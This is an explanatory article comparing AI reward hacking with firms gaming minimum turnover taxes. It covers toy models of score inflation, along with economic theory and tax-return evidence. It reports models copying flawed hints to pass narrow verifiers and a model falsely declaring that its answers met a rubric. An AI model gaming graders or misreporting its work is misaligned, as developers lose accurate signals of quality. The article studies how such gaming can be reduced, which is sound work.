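# Does overseeing AI with several gameable signals reduce reward hacking? Evidence from taxation and from model training

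## What is reward hacking, and why might more signals reduce it?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that raises an AI system's training score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It happens because developers can rarely measure what they want, so they train on something measurable that usually accompanies it, such as passing tests or getting a high rating from another model. One proposed remedy is to grade with several measurements, each open to a different trick, so that a trick that raises one score doesn't raise the others. Tax authorities adopted a version of this long before AI developers did. Several countries compute a firm's tax on two different quantities, and firms' tax returns show how they responded.

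### How a model learns from a score

Much of the final stage of a language model's training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they think of it as choosing outputs. Papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or a reward model. A signal is any measurement that rewards or judges the model's work.

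Many experiments on reward hacking use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so only score differences within the group affect training.

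In this procedure, the quality of an answer affects training only through the score. If the grader gives a wrong answer full marks, training reinforces that answer just as it would a right one.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which training uses. The pair is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

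J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. Moving from π to π′ improves the measurement and worsens the result.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the reward is hackable. If the reward also counts the bedroom, it never scores one set of cleaned rooms higher than another that the owner prefers, even though the kitchen is still unmeasured.

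In this simple example, the second signal removes every hack even though it is incomplete. But the result depends on what the signals leave out. If the kitchen were worth three points, cleaning the attic would again score higher than cleaning the kitchen but serve the owner worse. Skalse and colleagues also prove that once the set of possible policies includes all those that choose actions at random, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. So for realistic tasks, extra signals can at best make hacking rarer or less rewarding.

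The definition concerns what could happen, but experimenters mostly use "reward hacking" for the event itself, in which the score rises by means that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. They estimate true quality from known answers, or from a stronger grader that they keep out of training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the score itself is flawed from cases in which the agent finds a bug in its environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. Extra signals mainly help with flawed scores, while a bug usually needs to be fixed.

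### A run with a single grader

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks). Each prompt gives six digits and a table of rules, and the model must replace each digit with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer. The grader checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain at least one error. A model that copies the hint therefore passes the check with a wrong answer.

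The model, Qwen2-0.5B, has about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed it a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, or 320 sampled answers, with each of five random seeds. They tested it on 32 other prompts, with four answers each. On average, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes appeared in all five runs.

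Correctness fell even though the grader rewarded correct answers and copied hints equally. Moya and colleagues attribute the fall to two mechanisms. First, hacks influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, and here they outnumbered correct answers from the start, 39.1% to 30.5%. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour hacks even more, because all three kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose along with the score when hacks began as a tenth of accepted answers, but fell throughout when they began as half.

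Because the researchers taught the model the hack, the experiment shows how fast training can amplify a trick that a model already has, but not how often models find one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw a milder divergence without planting a hack. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with the cheap GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against checklists, and had three frontier models mark the same answers. Early in training, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the checklist items for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. Quality as judged by the three models rose somewhat and then levelled off, whereas in the digit task it had collapsed.

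Moya and colleagues also prove that, with a single fixed grader, the complete training log has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly hacks. A monitor that reads only the log therefore cannot tell the two situations apart, so information about correctness has to come from somewhere else. A second gameable signal is a poor substitute for knowing which answers are correct, but it can reject some of the wrong answers that the original grader accepts.

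### The signals in use

Developers in 2026 choose among a handful of signals, and each has a typical weakness.

- Tests and other rule-based checks run a program or compare a final answer with a known one. Their verdicts are exact but narrow: code can pass every available test and fail on an input that the tests omit. Checks on final answers also leave the reasoning unexamined, so a model can guess the answer and fabricate the steps, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out.
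- Rubrics are checklists for a particular prompt, with a weight on each item. The score is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies, and a model can neglect whatever the list leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, gains in completeness came alongside declines in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.
- Model judges are language models that read an answer and return a verdict, often item by item on a rubric. They sometimes accept a claim in place of the thing claimed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly declared its answers to satisfy the rubric when the requested derivation was missing. Cheap judges are especially lenient: in 19.8% of its verdicts on science items, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that a majority of the three frontier models refused, against 5.5% for the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.
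- Learned reward models are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They tend to favour longer and more agreeable answers, as *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) notes.
- People, or much stronger models, can check a small share of the outputs. Here the trouble is mostly cost. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, call real-time human evaluation at training scale prohibitively expensive. Stronger checkers make mistakes too: Mahmoud and colleagues' frontier models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

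*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes a training stage that combines rules, learned reward models and model judges. The reasoning is that rules are precise but limited in scope, reward models are steady but easy to hack, and model judges are harder to hack but noisy, so combining them should reduce the weakness of each. That is plausible, although the unsupported claims in *OPD Before RL* suggest that model judges can still be hacked.

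The idea of using several signals dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that combining several rewards might be more robust than using one. It proposed averaging the rewards or taking the lowest, but cautioned that some bad behaviours may game all of them at once.

In the digit task, a second grader could check only the first two digits. Each hint begins with a random wrong ten-digit sequence, which has about a one in four chance of having the right first two digits. The second grader would therefore reject roughly three quarters of the copied hints and none of the correct answers. Neither grader would check the other eight digits of the sequence.

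### The parallel with taxation

A tax base is the quantity a government taxes, such as a firm's profit, its turnover or the income in its published accounts. Governments would like to tax according to ability to pay, but nobody can observe that directly. They use the tax base as a proxy, which gives firms a reason to make the base look smaller than their real means.

They do so legally or illegally. Tax avoidance reduces the bill without deliberate deception, usually through artificial transactions or entities, according to Tax Research UK's *Tax abuse meets the glossary* (2023). Tax evasion is illegal, and usually involves making a false declaration or failing to make one. For example, a firm may be avoiding tax if it shifts profit to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, but it is evading tax if it leaves sales off its books. A United Nations paper (2014) warns that writers do not always distinguish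 the two terms.

The distinction between avoidance and evasion applies roughly to a model in training, even though the model has no law to break. Padding an answer for a grader that scores longer answers higher resembles avoidance, since the length is real but irrelevant to the answer's quality. Claiming that an answer includes a derivation when it doesn't looks more like evasion.

| Taxation | Model training |
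| --- | --- |
| Firm | Policy |
| Ability to pay | True quality |
| Tax base | Signal |
| Avoidance or evasion | Reward hacking |
| Audit | Check by a stronger grader |
| Paying the larger of two tax bills | Receiving the lower of two grades |
| Levying two taxes at once | Adding two scores |

The last two rows compare tax bills, which a firm wants low, with scores, which training pushes high. Under a minimum tax, a firm computes its tax on two bases and pays the larger amount, so a firm with bills of 100 and 60 pays 100. A training rule that keeps the lower grade likewise gives the policy the worse result, so a policy with grades of 0.9 and 0.6 receives 0.6. If the government levies both taxes, the firm pays 160, and if the training rule adds both grades, the policy receives 1.5.

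### Less gaming, moved gaming and lost honest work

When an overseer adds a signal, three quite different things can happen, and a rising or falling score does not separate them.

The total amount of gaming can fall. In the digit task, the model would then stop copying and work out all twelve digits, so more of its answers would be correct.

Gaming can also take a new form instead of declining, which economists and AI researchers would both want to count as a failure or at best a partial success. The model could work out the first pair, copy the rest of the hint and satisfy both graders with a wrong answer. The old trick would be gone, but just as many wrong answers might pass. Likewise, if the government measures both a firm's profit and its turnover, the firm may look for an arrangement that neither figure captures.

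Reducing gaming can also harm honest work. A tax on turnover takes money even from a firm that really made a loss, and a strict additional grader may reject correct answers in an unusual form. Training methods can do the same kind of harm. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, training against the hacks that audits had exposed also made correct answers rarer at first, because both shared parameters. They call the better result "selective control", where hacks become rarer but correct answers do not.

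Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring both hacks and correct answers as shares of all the model's answers. The share of hacks among accepted answers can mislead. Suppose a grader accepts 40% of answers and half of those are hacks, so hacks make up 20% of all answers. If later training raises acceptance to 90% and 40% of accepted answers are hacks, the share of hacks among accepted answers has fallen from 50% to 40%, but their share of all answers has risen from 20% to 36%.

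## When is it harder to game several measures than one?

Several measures are harder to game than one when each needs its own trick. They help much less when a single trick works on all of them, and adding a measure that is easy to fool can make gaming worse. A simple hypothetical model illustrates how large these effects could be.

### Inflating a score

An agent (a firm, an employee or a policy in training) produces work of some true quality. N signals measure that quality on the same scale and without noise, but the agent can inflate signal i by an amount g_i without improving the work. This takes effort c_i g_i²/2, so a little inflation takes little effort and each further bit takes more than the last. The overall score is a weighted average of the signals, with weights w_i that sum to one, and the agent maximises the score minus the total effort.

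One more unit of inflation on signal i raises the score by w_i and costs c_i g_i. The agent stops where these are equal, at g_i = w_i/c_i, and the score then exceeds true quality by

w_1²/c_1 + w_2²/c_2 + … + w_N²/c_N.

The weight is squared because a lower weight both gives the agent less reason to inflate a signal and passes less of that inflation on to the score. If all N signals have equal weight and the same cost c, the score is inflated by 1/(Nc). With c = 1, that is 1 for a single signal and 0.25 for four.

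In this case, the agent tampers just as much in total, because the g_i sum to 1/c for any N, but it spreads the tampering more thinly as N grows. Higher stakes can also undo the gain. If the score becomes four times as valuable to the agent, inflation quadruples, which exactly cancels the benefit of having four signals.

A policy in training spends no money, so for AI the "cost" has to stand for something else, such as how rarely a trick turns up in sampled answers. The smooth cost curve is doubtful here, since a trick may be hard to find the first time but very easy to repeat. Suppose instead that finding each trick has a fixed cost of 0.3, after which it raises its signal by a full point. With N signals, each trick adds 1/N to the average, so it is worth finding with three signals but not with four. The average is therefore inflated by 1 with one, two or three signals, and by zero with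 four or more. Extra signals still help, but only once there are four, so an experiment that stopped at three would find no effect.

### One trick for every signal

Now add an exploit that lifts every signal by the same amount h, at a cost of c_0 h²/2. It raises the average by h however many signals there are, so the agent chooses h = 1/c_0. Total inflation becomes

1/c_0 + 1/(Nc).

With c = 1 and c_0 = 4, the shared exploit is four times as costly as each separate one:

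| Signals | From separate exploits | From the shared exploit | Total inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The first three extra signals reduce inflation by 0.75, and the next twelve reduce it by only 0.19. Inflation never falls below 0.25, however many signals are added. Once adding signals helps little, an overseer does better to make the shared exploit harder to use, or to find a signal on which the exploit fails.

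How well several signals protect against gaming depends less on their number than on how often they accept the same bad answers, which experimenters can measure. For example, sixteen model judges that all accept an unsupported claim of success may be little better than one.

### Easy signals and hard ones

Signals usually differ in how hard they are to game. Suppose there are two, with difficulties of 1 and 9, and no exploit works on both. If the score is their plain average, the agent inflates the easy signal by 0.5 and the hard one by 0.06. This raises the score by 0.28, and nine tenths of the increase comes from the easy signal.

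An overseer who used only the hard signal would have faced inflation of 1/9 (0.11). Adding the easy signal at equal weight more than doubled that inflation. In this model, a second signal with equal weight reduces inflation only if it is more than a third as hard to game as the first.

Now suppose that the agent receives the lower of the two scores. Inflating one signal alone achieves nothing, so the agent has to raise both by the same amount g, at a combined cost of (1 + 9)g²/2. It stops at g = 0.10, and the hard signal accounts for nine tenths of the cost. The best weighted average, with weights of 0.1 on the easy signal and 0.9 on the hard one, allows the same inflation. But the overseer would have to know the cost of each exploit to choose those weights, and doesn't need to know it to take the lower score.

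This advantage of taking the lower score depends on both signals measuring the same thing on the same scale, without noise. If the easy signal reads a full point lower than the hard one on honest work, the agent inflates only the easy signal, by 1 point, which is far worse than the 0.28 under the average. The lower of two noisy readings tends to be too low, so noise penalizes honest work. Taking the lower score also does not stop an exploit that raises both scores.

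### Choosing the weights

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies how to choose the weights under the same quadratic cost. In one example, about credit scores, a consumer can use a smaller share of each credit limit by spreading her spending over several cards, but this doesn't make her more likely to repay. An intermediary combines several such features into a score, and a lender sees only the score.

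In Ball's main comparison, where the features' errors are independent, the lender gives a feature less weight when borrowers differ more in their ability to distort it. Even an easily distorted feature does no harm if all borrowers can distort it equally well, because they all gain the same number of points and the lender can subtract them. When their ability differs, the lender cannot tell a sound borrower from a weaker one who is better at distorting. Randomising the weights brings no improvement within Ball's linear model.

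The toy model doesn't capture this point because it treats all inflation as harmful. The point also matters for AI training. GRPO responds only to score differences within a group of answers, so an exploit influences training when some of the sampled answers use it and others don't.

Ball also finds a reason to fix the decision rule in advance. If a low weight discourages borrowers from distorting a feature, the feature becomes more trustworthy, and a lender who could see it separately would start to rely on it more. Borrowers would expect this and distort it again. Showing the lender only a combined score reduces the problem, and a lender who can commit to a decision rule does better still. AI developers who set the reward before training make roughly this kind of commitment, unless they keep revising the reward.

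Weights can sometimes do more than dilute gaming, because the flaws of different measures can cancel out. In 1994 Feltham and Xie worked out the best way to combine measures that each reward the wrong mix of activities. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, restates their formula for an agent who is indifferent to risk. Let the vector d list the value of each activity to the principal (the person whom the agent works for), and let each column of a matrix Y list how strongly one measure responds to each activity. The best weights are

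s = (Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d,

which bring the combined measure, Ys, as close as possible to d. If the match is exact, the agent does just what the principal would want.

For example, if reasoning and clear explanation are equally valuable and padding is worthless, then d = (1, 1, 0). A signal that rewards reasoning and padding, (1, 0, 1), gives the overseer a quarter of the attainable net benefit when used alone at its best weight. If the overseer adds a signal that rewards clarity and penalises padding, (0, 1, −1), the two add up to (1, 1, 0) and give the whole benefit, even though each signal is flawed. But if the added signal rewards both clarity and padding, (0, 1, 1), the best combination gives only a third.

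Budde gives a general condition for an exact match, which he calls balance: any change in behaviour that moves one measure must also move another measure or the principal's own objective. If a balanced set contains no redundant measures, losing any one of them breaks the match. The condition is hard to apply in practice because the overseer has to know how every measure responds to every activity, including tricks nobody has tried yet.

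### When people can hide the tax base

Under the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem of 1976, a benchmark result in public economics, a government gains nothing by taxing goods as well as income if it can tax income at varying rates and people's preferences among goods don't depend on how much they work. Boadway, Marchand and Pestieau (1992), in *Towards a Theory of the Direct-Indirect Tax Mix*, show that this changes when people can evade the income tax. People who hide income still spend it, so a tax on purchases reaches part of what the income tax misses.

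They assume that nobody can evade the tax on goods, which amounts to adding a signal that nobody can game. Casamatta and Cremer (2025), in *Tax avoidance and commodity tax differentiation*, say the case for a second tax is unsurprising under that assumption. In their own model, firms can also conceal sales, at a cost that rises with the share they conceal. The best mix still includes taxes on goods, because declared income and purchases together reveal more about a person's real means than declared income alone. This model is closer to the situation of AI developers, who seldom have a signal that nobody can game.

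The second tax can itself distort what people buy. In *Trading Off Tax Distortion and Tax Evasion*, Richter and Boadway (2001) combine a broad tax on wages, which people can evade, with a narrow tax on a good such as petrol, which they can't. The petrol tax pushes even honest people towards other goods. Richter and Boadway prove that, under standard assumptions about attitudes to risk, some petrol tax is still worthwhile whenever people evade the wage tax. A small petrol tax barely distorts purchases, but the distortion grows with the rate, so it is easy to set the tax too high.

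Richter and Boadway also object that earlier models assumed a cost of evasion, when the real cost is the risk of getting caught. The same objection applies to the toy model, because it treats each cost of cheating c_i as fixed, whereas a real overseer can raise that cost by checking more often.

### Qualities that nobody measures

An agent can also do badly by neglecting whatever the measures leave out, without faking anything. In the opening example of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder on the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking or writing.

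Their analysis of home building shows how serious this can be. A contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which she can't. He is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them, so on a fixed wage he divides them as the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes him put all his attention into it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured care, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

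This result is extreme because an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. In the more general version, the best bonus on the measured task has the same sign as

B_1 − B_2 C_12/C_22.

Here B_1 and B_2 are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C_12 is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C_22 is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. C_12 is positive when the tasks compete, which makes the best bonus for the measured task smaller, and possibly zero or negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C_12 is negative and the best bonus is larger.

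A second measure can help a lot if it covers the neglected task. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. Counting the pieces a second way would not improve quality, no matter how hard that count was to falsify.

### A theorem about AI models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI. They start from five axioms:

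1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, N in all, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is smaller than N.
3. The way the model divides its effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The model's effort is limited.
5. Every tool that the model can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools. With ten tools that all interact, there are at least 55 dimensions.

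They also make the substantial assumption that the model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. A covered quality has the weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, and an uncovered one has (1 − λ)w_i. Here w_i is what the quality is worth to the developer, r_i is the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the model follows the reward instead of the developer's real aims.

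Uncovered qualities therefore get the lowest weight relative to their worth. From this and the first four axioms, Wang and Huang prove that the model never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered quality, and usually puts in less. As a result, the developer gets less value than the model could have produced with the same effort. The theorem is about neglect, so it doesn't cover a model that fakes a derivation to satisfy a rubric. It also doesn't give the size of the loss.

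The conclusion still holds with extra signals if they leave at least one quality unmeasured. Wang and Huang accept that it fails once the evaluation covers every quality, but they consider full coverage unrealistic outside areas such as formal verification. Even with full coverage, the model would divide its effort wrongly if the rewards were out of proportion to what the qualities are worth.

A numerical example shows what extra signals do in the meantime. There are four equally valuable qualities, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. λ is one half, and the reward for each covered quality equals its worth. Ideally, each quality would get 25% of the effort.

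| Qualities covered | Effort on each uncovered quality | Value, as a share of the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.3% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | none left uncovered | 100% |

Each new signal improves the overall result here, but it also draws effort away from the qualities that no signal covers yet. A new signal doesn't always improve the result, though. With λ at 0.2, covering a second quality lowers the value from 99.5% to 99.4% of the best possible.

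Wang and Huang argue that hacking grows without limit as models gain tools. The fifth axiom does imply that the covered share of quality shrinks towards zero, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. But their argument also assumes that lower coverage means worse distortion, which the main theorem doesn't show. In the example, lower coverage gives a better result. With λ at one half, the result is worth 99.5% of the best possible when one quality out of 100 is covered, compared with 94.5% when one out of four is covered.

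This is because the formula makes the generous assumption that an AI model has the right priorities for qualities the reward doesn't cover. Under this assumption, a model with no evaluation at all would divide its effort perfectly, much like the contractor on a fixed wage. If the assumption is false, uncovered qualities could suffer far more than the example suggests, but the theorem doesn't show this.

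### Three predictions

Together, these models make three predictions that tax records and training experiments can test.

1. If each signal needs its own exploit, adding signals reduces score inflation, provided that the new signals aren't much easier to game than the old ones. The fall may be gradual, or it may come only once the separate exploits stop being worth the trouble.
2. If one exploit works on every signal, inflation levels off at a floor as signals are added. A group of graders with a shared blind spot should therefore protect less well than an equally large group whose errors differ.
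3. Qualities that no signal covers suffer as the agent shifts effort to the covered ones, unless work on one also improves the other. To detect this, an overseer has to measure some quality that doesn't count towards the score.

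## What did firms do when taxed on the larger of profits or turnover?

Firms claimed fewer invented costs once those costs stopped lowering their tax bills. But some learned to game the limits of the new rule, and the tax fell heavily on honest firms with thin profit margins. The most detailed evidence comes from Pakistan, Honduras, Hungary and Guatemala, which all set a minimum company tax based on turnover (a firm's total sales).

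These minimum taxes test the prediction that a second signal reduces gaming if it has to be gamed in a different way from the first. A firm that invents a cost lowers its reported profit but not its turnover.

### Why use turnover?

Profit is turnover minus costs, so a firm can understate profit by hiding sales or inventing costs. Inventing costs is often easier. *Accounting versus real production responses among firms to tax incentives* (Mosberger, 2016) mentions anecdotal evidence that Hungarian firms pay for invoices without buying anything. They can also write off materials as expired or stolen.

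A firm can also hide sales from a turnover tax, but it gains little because the rate is so low. At Pakistan's main rates, hiding 100 rupees of sales saves a firm 35 rupees if it is taxed on profits but only half a rupee if it is taxed on turnover.

However, turnover is a poor measure of a firm's ability to pay. A wholesaler that keeps 1% of its sales as profit owes the same turnover tax as a software company that has equal sales and keeps 30%. The tax also accumulates along supply chains. A mill pays tax when it sells flour to a bakery, and the bakery pays tax again on bread whose price includes the flour. For these reasons, economists usually advise governments to tax profit instead.

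### The Pakistani rule

Pakistan has had a minimum tax since 1991. In 2006, 2007 and 2009, most companies owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was larger. The two amounts are equal at a profit margin of 1.43% (0.5/35).

Suppose a company has a turnover of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 5 million. The table shows the tax it owes, in millions of rupees, as it reports more fake costs.

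| Invented costs | Reported profit | Profit tax | Turnover tax | Tax due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 3.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each million rupees of invented costs saves a company 350,000 rupees in tax until its reported margin falls to 1.43%. Further invented costs save nothing, but they still take effort and might be discovered. A company that would otherwise have reported no profit therefore has a reason to report a profit of 1.43 million rupees.

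The company still hides the other 3.57 million. Under the minimum tax, a company saves no more tax by lowering its reported margin below 1.43%, but one that already reports a higher margin has no new reason to be honest.

### Firms gathered at the switch point

Researchers can't see invented costs in a tax return, so they look for what economists call bunching, where unusually many firms report the profit margin at which the tax switches between profits and turnover. Without this switch, the number of firms should vary smoothly from one margin to the next. Firms that would have reported a slightly lower margin move up to the switch point because of the rule. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and count how many more firms are at the switch point than the curve predicts. The larger this excess, the further firms must have moved.

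Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, applied the method to about 23,000 Pakistani company tax returns from 2006 to 2010. They found a sharp peak at 1.43%, and it followed the rule:

- Small, recently registered companies paid only 20% on profit, which put their switch point at 2.5%. Their peak was there too.
- The government suspended the minimum tax in 2008. The peak vanished, and more companies reported margins between zero and 1.43%.
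- In 2010 the turnover tax rate was 1%, which moved the main switch point to 2.86%. The peak moved with it.

It is hard to think of anything but the tax that would produce all three changes.

The other countries' rules had different rates, and firms gathered at different margins accordingly.

| Country | Tax on profit | Minimum | Switch point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | 35% | 0.5% of turnover | 1.43% |
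| Honduras | 25% | 1.5% of turnover | 6% |
| Guatemala | 31% | 0.93% of turnover | 3% |
| Hungary | Same rate on either base | Taxable income of at least 2% of net turnover | 2% |

In Honduras, the rule applied from 2014 to 2017 to firms with revenue above 10 million lempiras (about $400,000). Lobel, Scot and Zúniga (2022), in *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses*, found that larger firms' reported profit margins clustered around 6% in those years but not before. A few industries had a lower minimum rate of 0.75%, and their margins peaked at 3%, where the two taxes were equal. *Three Essays in Public Finance in Developing Countries*, by Alejos Marroquín (2018), documents the same kind of peak in Guatemala. Slovakia set minimum tax bills as fixed amounts, and *Corporate Minimum Tax and the Elasticity of Taxable Income* found that many companies there moved from reporting no taxable income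 towards the new minimum.

### Misreporting or lower output?

A peak doesn't prove that firms had been cheating. A turnover tax gives firms a reason to sell less, because it takes a share of every sale. If a firm gives up its least profitable sales, its average margin rises, which could also move it to the switch point.

Best and colleagues show that this effect is far too small. In their model, a tax on pure profit doesn't discourage production, while a turnover tax of 0.5% leaves a company with 99.5 rupees of each extra 100 it earns in sales. Let ε be the percentage by which output falls when the share that a company keeps falls by 1%. The change in reported margin is then approximately

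(turnover tax rate)² / (profit tax rate) × ε + reduction in invented costs as a share of turnover.

With rates of 0.5% and 35%, the number multiplying ε is only 0.00007. The main group of companies raised their margins by about one percentage point. Explaining that without evasion would require an ε of 134, meaning that a 0.5% tax made companies cut output by about two thirds. Even if ε were 5, which is higher than empirical studies suggest, the estimated fall in evasion would hardly change. If the profit tax discourages production, the evidence for evasion is stronger, because replacing it with a small turnover tax would then encourage output and reduce margins.

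Another, innocent explanation is that companies taxed on turnover may not bother to list all their costs, because they gain nothing by doing so. Best and colleagues checked this using the 42 cost lines on the Pakistani tax form. Companies just below the switch point filled in no fewer lines than those above it, and the pattern was the same in 2008, when there was no minimum tax. This makes careless reporting unlikely, although the test wouldn't detect a company that filled in every line but left out some of its expense receipts.

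The Hungarian rule began in mid-2007, and the peak was already visible in that year's returns, which left firms little time to reorganise production. Mosberger also tested directly for changes in production by comparing affected firms, which had reported margins below 2% for three years, with firms that had reported between 2% and 8%. The reform had no significant effect on employment or wages by 2008. Investment as a share of total assets fell in both groups, but slightly less in the affected firms. These are short-run results, so they don't rule out slower damage to production.

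The types of cost that fell also suggest misreporting. Among Hungarian firms that moved from below the switch point to a margin between 2% and 6%, material costs fell by 2.5% of turnover in the year of the reform, compared with 1.3% for similar firms a year earlier. In Honduras, reported spending on goods and materials was almost 5% of revenue lower among firms just large enough to face the minimum tax. Labour and financial costs, which are better documented, did not show a similar drop.

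### How much less did firms cheat?

Best and colleagues' most famous result is that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. This estimate comes from the companies that paid 35% on profit in 2006, 2007 and 2009. Their margins rose by 0.96 percentage points, which is 67% of the 1.43% margin at the switch point. The percentage is large partly because the margin is small. The fall in invented costs was only about 1% of turnover.

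The estimates for other groups are much lower, at 17% of profit for companies that paid the lower profit tax rate of 20%, and 15% for the main group in 2010. Companies on the lower rate had less to gain from inventing costs, and in 2010 some companies may not yet have adjusted to the new switch point. The 67% estimate is also the most sensitive to how the researchers draw the smooth curve, so it is better to treat it as the top of a range than as typical.

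Lobel and colleagues' results for Honduras are close to the lower Pakistani figures. Larger firms raised their reported margins by 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points once inventing costs no longer reduced their tax. After allowing for lower output, this implies they had inflated their costs by 13–17% of profits. The response was smaller in 2014, the first year of the tax.

Alejos Marroquín estimates a much higher figure for Guatemala, where firms would hide at least 58% of their true profits without the minimum tax. The estimate compares firms that faced the tax with firms eligible for an exemption. But some firms became eligible by misreporting their costs, so the comparison group may cheat more than usual and make the estimate too high. Many eligible firms also gathered at the 3% switch point, apparently because they hadn't claimed the exemption. Their response implies that misreporting fell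 by only about 10–18% of reported profits.

### Compliance against production

If turnover is harder to understate, a government could tax it and forget about profit. Best and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. In their model, the government chooses what share of its costs a company may deduct, from all of them (a profit tax) to none (a turnover tax). At the best choice,

distortion of production = evasion as a share of reported profit × responsiveness of evasion ÷ responsiveness of output.

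A profit tax doesn't distort production, while a full turnover tax distorts it most. If companies couldn't cheat, the government should let them deduct all their costs. If they can cheat, it should always disallow at least some costs, because the first small step away from a profit tax reduces cheating but barely affects production. The more strongly cheating responds to tax compared with output, the more costs the government should disallow.

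Best and colleagues simulated replacing Pakistan's 35% profit tax with a turnover tax that left companies' total after-tax profits unchanged. The turnover tax rate came to 0.5%, and revenue rose by 74%. Letting companies deduct about half of their costs raised revenue by 76%, so the simple turnover tax achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

In the model, the government could collect much more without leaving companies worse off because companies would spend less on cheating. Tax revenue and after-tax profits add up to true profits minus the cost of cheating, which includes the efficiency companies lose by dealing in cash or keeping poor accounts. If after-tax profits stay the same, the savings on cheating must therefore cover both the extra revenue and any loss of production. The gain to the country is smaller if part of the cost of cheating is a payment to someone else, such as the fee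 for a false invoice, rather than wasted resources. The simulation also leaves out the tax that accumulates along supply chains.

A minimum tax instead lets companies above the switch point deduct all their costs and those below it deduct none. Best and colleagues doubt that this abrupt change is ideal. They see a case for it if companies with low reported margins cheat more, as their estimates tentatively suggest, and if a more gradual rule would be too complicated to administer.

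### Escaping the second tax

Governments often exempt some firms from a minimum tax, and in Honduras and Guatemala firms misreported other figures to qualify.

A Honduran firm with almost no profit owed almost no tax if its revenue was L9.99 million, but 1.5% of its revenue, or L150,000, if its revenue was L10 million. From 2014, an unusual number of firms reported revenue just below L10 million. When the government raised the threshold to L300 million in 2018, that cluster disappeared.

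Lobel and colleagues estimate that the firms that moved furthest cut their reported revenue by 15–30% to escape the minimum tax. Most of the others would have needed a smaller cut, and the estimate is imprecise. Still, it shows that turnover is not always hard to understate. Hiding L100 of sales ordinarily saves L1.50 in minimum tax, but a firm just above the threshold could avoid the tax entirely by hiding a little revenue.

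Some of these firms may really have sold less, but others must have hidden sales. The tax authority could check part of a firm's revenue against reports from others, such as large customers and card companies. Bunching was 65% larger among firms for which these reports covered less than the median share of revenue. If firms were only selling less, it's hard to see why coverage should matter so much. Firms with better coverage also bunched, but the reports usually left much of their revenue unchecked too.

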